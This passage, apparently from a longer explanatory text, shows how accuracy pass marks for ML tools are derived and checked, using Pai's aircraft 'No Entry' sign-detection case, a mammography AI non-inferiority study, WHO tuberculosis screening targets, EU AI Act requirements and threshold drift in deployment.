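Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a full derivation for an aircraft emergency-braking system. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the pilots if they approach one. (The system can also brake by itself, but Pai covers only the warning.)

The derivation starts with how serious a failure would be. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so losing a warning counts as "minor", and aviation guidance allows a minor failure at most once per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis divided this allowance among the system's parts and limited missed signs to 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets an average of two such signs per flight, so Pai halves the limit to a 2 in 10,000 chance of a miss per sign.

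The model examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system warns the pilots if the model finds the sign in at least x of them. If the model misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, then

chance of missing the sign = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 13 − x to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Pai sets x, the confirmation threshold, at 6, so the system misses a sign only if the model misses it in at least 7 images. This keeps the chance within the limit as long as p is no more than 12.4%. Pai requires a p of at most 10%, which gives a chance of about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the limit.

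The same formula gives the results for other confirmation thresholds. The last row again assumes independence and uses an invented rate of 10% for images in which the model detects a nonexistent sign.

| Images in which the model must find the sign | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest miss rate per image that meets the limit | 17% | 12% | 8% |
| Chance of a false alarm in 12 images without a sign | 1 in 230 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 20,000 |

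A lower confirmation threshold allows a weaker model but produces more false alarms. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The derivation therefore sets a limit on the number of misses but can't determine the best confirmation threshold.

Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio", the share of the 12 images in which the model may miss the sign. It is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12:

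(12 × 0.1 + √(12 × 0.1 × 0.9)) ÷ 12 = 0.187.

That is just over 2 images, although the system still issues a warning after 6 misses. A model with a miss rate of exactly 10% would exceed the ratio on about 11% of approaches, so the ratio is more useful as a sign that the model may be getting worse than as a limit for every approach.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. A model that misses 10% of signs in all 12 images and never misses the others has the required 10% miss rate per image, but it misses one sign in 10 altogether, which is 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the images aren't independent and argues that the assumption is good enough for setting the requirements but not for checking that a system meets them.

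Checking whether a system meets the pass mark takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that developers need about 26,400 independent images to estimate the error rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, they would need about 15,000 separate approaches without a miss.

### Taking credit for the user

This derivation depends on the pilot's reaction time, which Pai takes to be 3 seconds. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second and can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. The model must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the model to examine its 12 images. If the pilot took 4 seconds to react, the model would have time for only about 2 images.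 A pilot who has heard several false warnings might easily take an extra second to look for the sign before braking.

The pilot also affects how serious a miss is, because losing the warning is "minor" only if the pilot should see the sign anyway. Suppose pilots without the system overlook one sign in 1,000. If they are just as careful with the system, and respond to every warning, only 2 signs in 10 million will be missed by both pilot and system. But if they have come to depend on the warnings and overlook one in 20 of the signs that the system misses, both will miss one sign in 100,000, which is 50 times as many. Pilots without the system would still miss 100 times more than that, so the system could be worth installing even though its safety case is badly wrong.

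Any advisory tool needs a similar calculation. A real case gets through if the tool and the user both miss it, or if the tool catches it and the user rejects the alert:

share of real cases missed = (1 − sensitivity) × m + sensitivity × r,

where m is the share of the tool's misses that the user also misses, and r is the share of correct alerts that the user rejects.

Suppose a hospital is considering setting A from the running example and will accept at most 5 missed cases in every 100. The tool alone misses 10. Its developer points out that staff catch 75% of cases without the tool, and assumes that they will also catch 75% of the cases the tool misses and act on every correct alert. On these assumptions, 2.5 cases are missed and the tool passes. It fails if staff actually catch 40% of the cases it misses and reject 5% of its correct alerts, because 10.5 cases are then missed.

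The developer's assumptions are probably too generous. Cases that a tool misses are often hard for people too. For example, fog can hide a sign from both the camera and the pilot. A misleading tool can also make people miss problems they would have caught alone, as in the life-support experiment described earlier.

A safety case should therefore take m and r from tests in which people use the tool at a realistic workload, including on cases where it fails to give a needed alert. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to set m at 1, which assumes that users catch none of the tool's misses. Setting A would then fail the hospital's criterion however well the staff responded to its alerts.

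### An absolute limit or a comparison with current practice

Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000 doesn't depend on how well pilots do without the system. An absolute limit like this is easy to state, but it can rule out useful tools. A braking system that missed one sign in 100 would miss 50 times as many as the limit allows, but would still warn a distracted pilot 99 times out of 100. Rejecting it makes sense if pilots would come to depend on it, or if its false alarms would do more harm than its warnings would prevent.

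The alternative is to require that a tool be no worse than current practice. No study can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance they will accept. The tool passes if the confidence interval rules out a loss larger than the margin. In the MASAI trial, the margin was 20% more interval cancers.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. The researchers ran Google's mammography software on past scans from 115,973 women in the British health service and compared its results with those of the first person who had read each scan. The software passed on both measures, with a sensitivity of 54.1% (43.7% for the first reader) and a specificity of 94.3% (95.2% for the first reader). Both sensitivities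 are low because the study counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the scan.

The researchers agreed on the margin in advance and describe it as strict by the standards of earlier breast-screening studies. But 5 points of specificity affects many more women than 5 points of sensitivity, because only about 173 of every 10,000 women in the study had cancer. Per 10,000 women, the margin would allow the software to miss about 9 more cancers than the first reader and flag about 490 more healthy women, doubling the first reader's false alarms. The software actually flagged about 18 more cancers and 88 more healthy women per 10,000. That is about 5 false alarms per extra cancer, and separate margins for the two error rates don't show whether this is worthwhile.

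Comparing a tool with current practice can also lower the standard over time. If each new version only has to come within 5 percentage points of the previous version's sensitivity, three updates could reduce sensitivity by nearly 15 points without any of them failing. Comparing every version with the original standard prevents this.

### WHO's minimum for tuberculosis tests

A third approach is to have experts agree on a minimum. The World Health Organization (WHO) does this for tuberculosis screening tests, including software that reads chest X-rays. Anyone who screens positive then has a more accurate diagnostic test. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) gives manufacturers the current figures that new tests should achieve.

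WHO used a model to find combinations of sensitivity and specificity that would meet two targets. Screening and diagnosis together should find at least 60% of people with tuberculosis, and about 5% of the people sent for a diagnostic test should have the disease. WHO chose 5% because researchers have evaluated the diagnostic tests in groups with roughly that base rate, so doctors can interpret the results as intended. The minimum figures are for populations where 1% of people have tuberculosis, and the optimal figures are for populations where 0.25% do.

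Three kinds of test emerged. The last two rows show WHO's estimates for 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, when each test just meets its minimum.

| | Accurate single test | Sensitive test, used with a second screening test | Specific single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Minimum specificity | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Optimal sensitivity | 95% | 95% | 70% |
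| Optimal specificity | 95% | 85% | 98% |
| People sent for a diagnostic test | 200 | 125 | 25 |
| People diagnosed, out of 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The running example has the same 1% base rate. Setting A, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would meet the first two minimums but not the third. Setting B, with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would meet only the third. Whether either setting passes therefore depends on how a screening programme plans to use it.

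The targets don't fully explain the figures. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have a PPV of 4.3%, slightly below the 5% target, so WHO may have rounded the specificity down. A test with 60% sensitivity would need a specificity of only about 89% to meet the target. WHO probably set the minimum at 98%, which gives a PPV of 23%, to limit the cost of diagnostic testing.

The specific test also misses the 60% target, since it leads to a diagnosis for only half of the people with tuberculosis. WHO made an exception because a cheap, portable test could reach people whom existing tests don't. WHO estimates that the specific test would find more cases than the accurate one if it reached more than 1.6 times as many people. WHO applied the same reasoning to diagnostic tests. *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025)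 reports that a less accurate test can find as many cases as current practice, or more, if it is easier to get.

WHO has also changed its figures as screening has expanded. Its 2014 profile described a "triage" test with an optimal sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 80%, according to *Study Guidance for TB Triage Tests* (2019). In 2021, WHO extended its recommendation for community screening to places with a base rate of 0.5%, down from 1%. The new optimal figures are meant for a base rate of 0.25%, at which the 2014 test would have a PPV of only 1.2%. Raising its specificity to 95% would bring the PPV to 4.5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, no test in the model could meet the targets.

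Setting the pass mark took judgement, as it did with Google's 10% rule for code checks. WHO surveyed a group of experts, counted 80% agreement as consensus and invited public comments. The model could then be used to work out which tests would find 60% of cases, but not whether 60% was enough. WHO describes the criteria as "indicative rather than absolute".

The estimates also assume that everyone who screens positive has the diagnostic test. If only 70% did, the accurate test would lead to 5.6 diagnoses instead of 8 and fall short of the target. Screening programmes therefore need to measure attendance as well as the test's accuracy.

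### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum accuracy for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used in employment, credit assessment and medical devices. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level, and their instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy. A declared sensitivity and specificity would help a hospital compare tools, but the hospital would still have to calculate the positive predictive value for its own patients.

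The Act deals with over-reliance separately. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Many people in the earlier experiments followed wrong advice despite a general warning, so a provider could warn users about the bias without making them better at catching errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it cause the bias. For example, a hospital that gives staff ten seconds per alert could undo the benefit of a well-designed warning.

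For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, 1% will get through. If the same lookalikes fool both people, the figure could be as high as 10%.

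None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

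The delay is partly because technical standards aren't ready. Under the Act, a system is presumed to meet the requirements covered by official European standards if it follows those standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until they publish more, providers have little official guidance on what "appropriate" accuracy means.

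### Checking the pass mark in use

A tool can pass its test and then fail in use because the cases have changed. This happened to Google's mammography software when researchers ran it on incoming scans at 12 London screening sites from November 2023 to February 2024. They had set its thresholds using scans from several years earlier. The software's results didn't affect anyone's care.

After about two weeks, the researchers compared how many women the software and the first reader would have recalled for more tests. They wanted the software to recall at most 2 percentage points more than the first reader. It was recalling far more, so they raised the thresholds.

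| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate in the same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software's recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate in the same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

With the original thresholds, the software's recall rates at the two services were 7.5 and 7.0 points above the first reader's. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so nearly all of the extra recalls were false alarms. This put the software's specificity more than 5 points below the first reader's, outside the margin it had met on the older scans. With the new thresholds, the gap in recall rates just met the 2-point target at service 1 but was still 5.3 points at service 2.

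Changing the threshold could help because the software could still separate cancers from healthy scans as well as before. The researchers suggest several causes for the shift, including new machines. In the older data, the software had already recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of mammography machine, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. The human readers had also begun to flag a smaller share of healthy women, and the mix of women had changed. The researchers expect that larger changes in imaging could require retraining the model.

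They used the recall rate because it was available within days, whereas interval cancers may take years to appear. But a normal recall rate doesn't show that a tool is still catching enough cancers. The whole deployment included only 73 cancers found at screening, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The researchers estimate that checking a 5-point margin takes 150 to 200 such cancers. At this deployment's detection rate, that would mean screening about 19,000 to 25,000 women. A service could get an earlier warning by regularly running the software on a fixed set of scans with known outcomes, as long as the set included scans from its current machines.

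A safety case can specify these checks in advance, including what change in the recall rate should trigger a review and who may change the threshold. It should also require users to be retested after a threshold change, because the advice they see will change. Even if the software had caught every cancer at service 1, only about 6% of its alerts would have been right at the original threshold, and about 11% at the new one. Radiologists might respond differently to those two rates, but the deployment couldn't test this because they never saw the alerts.
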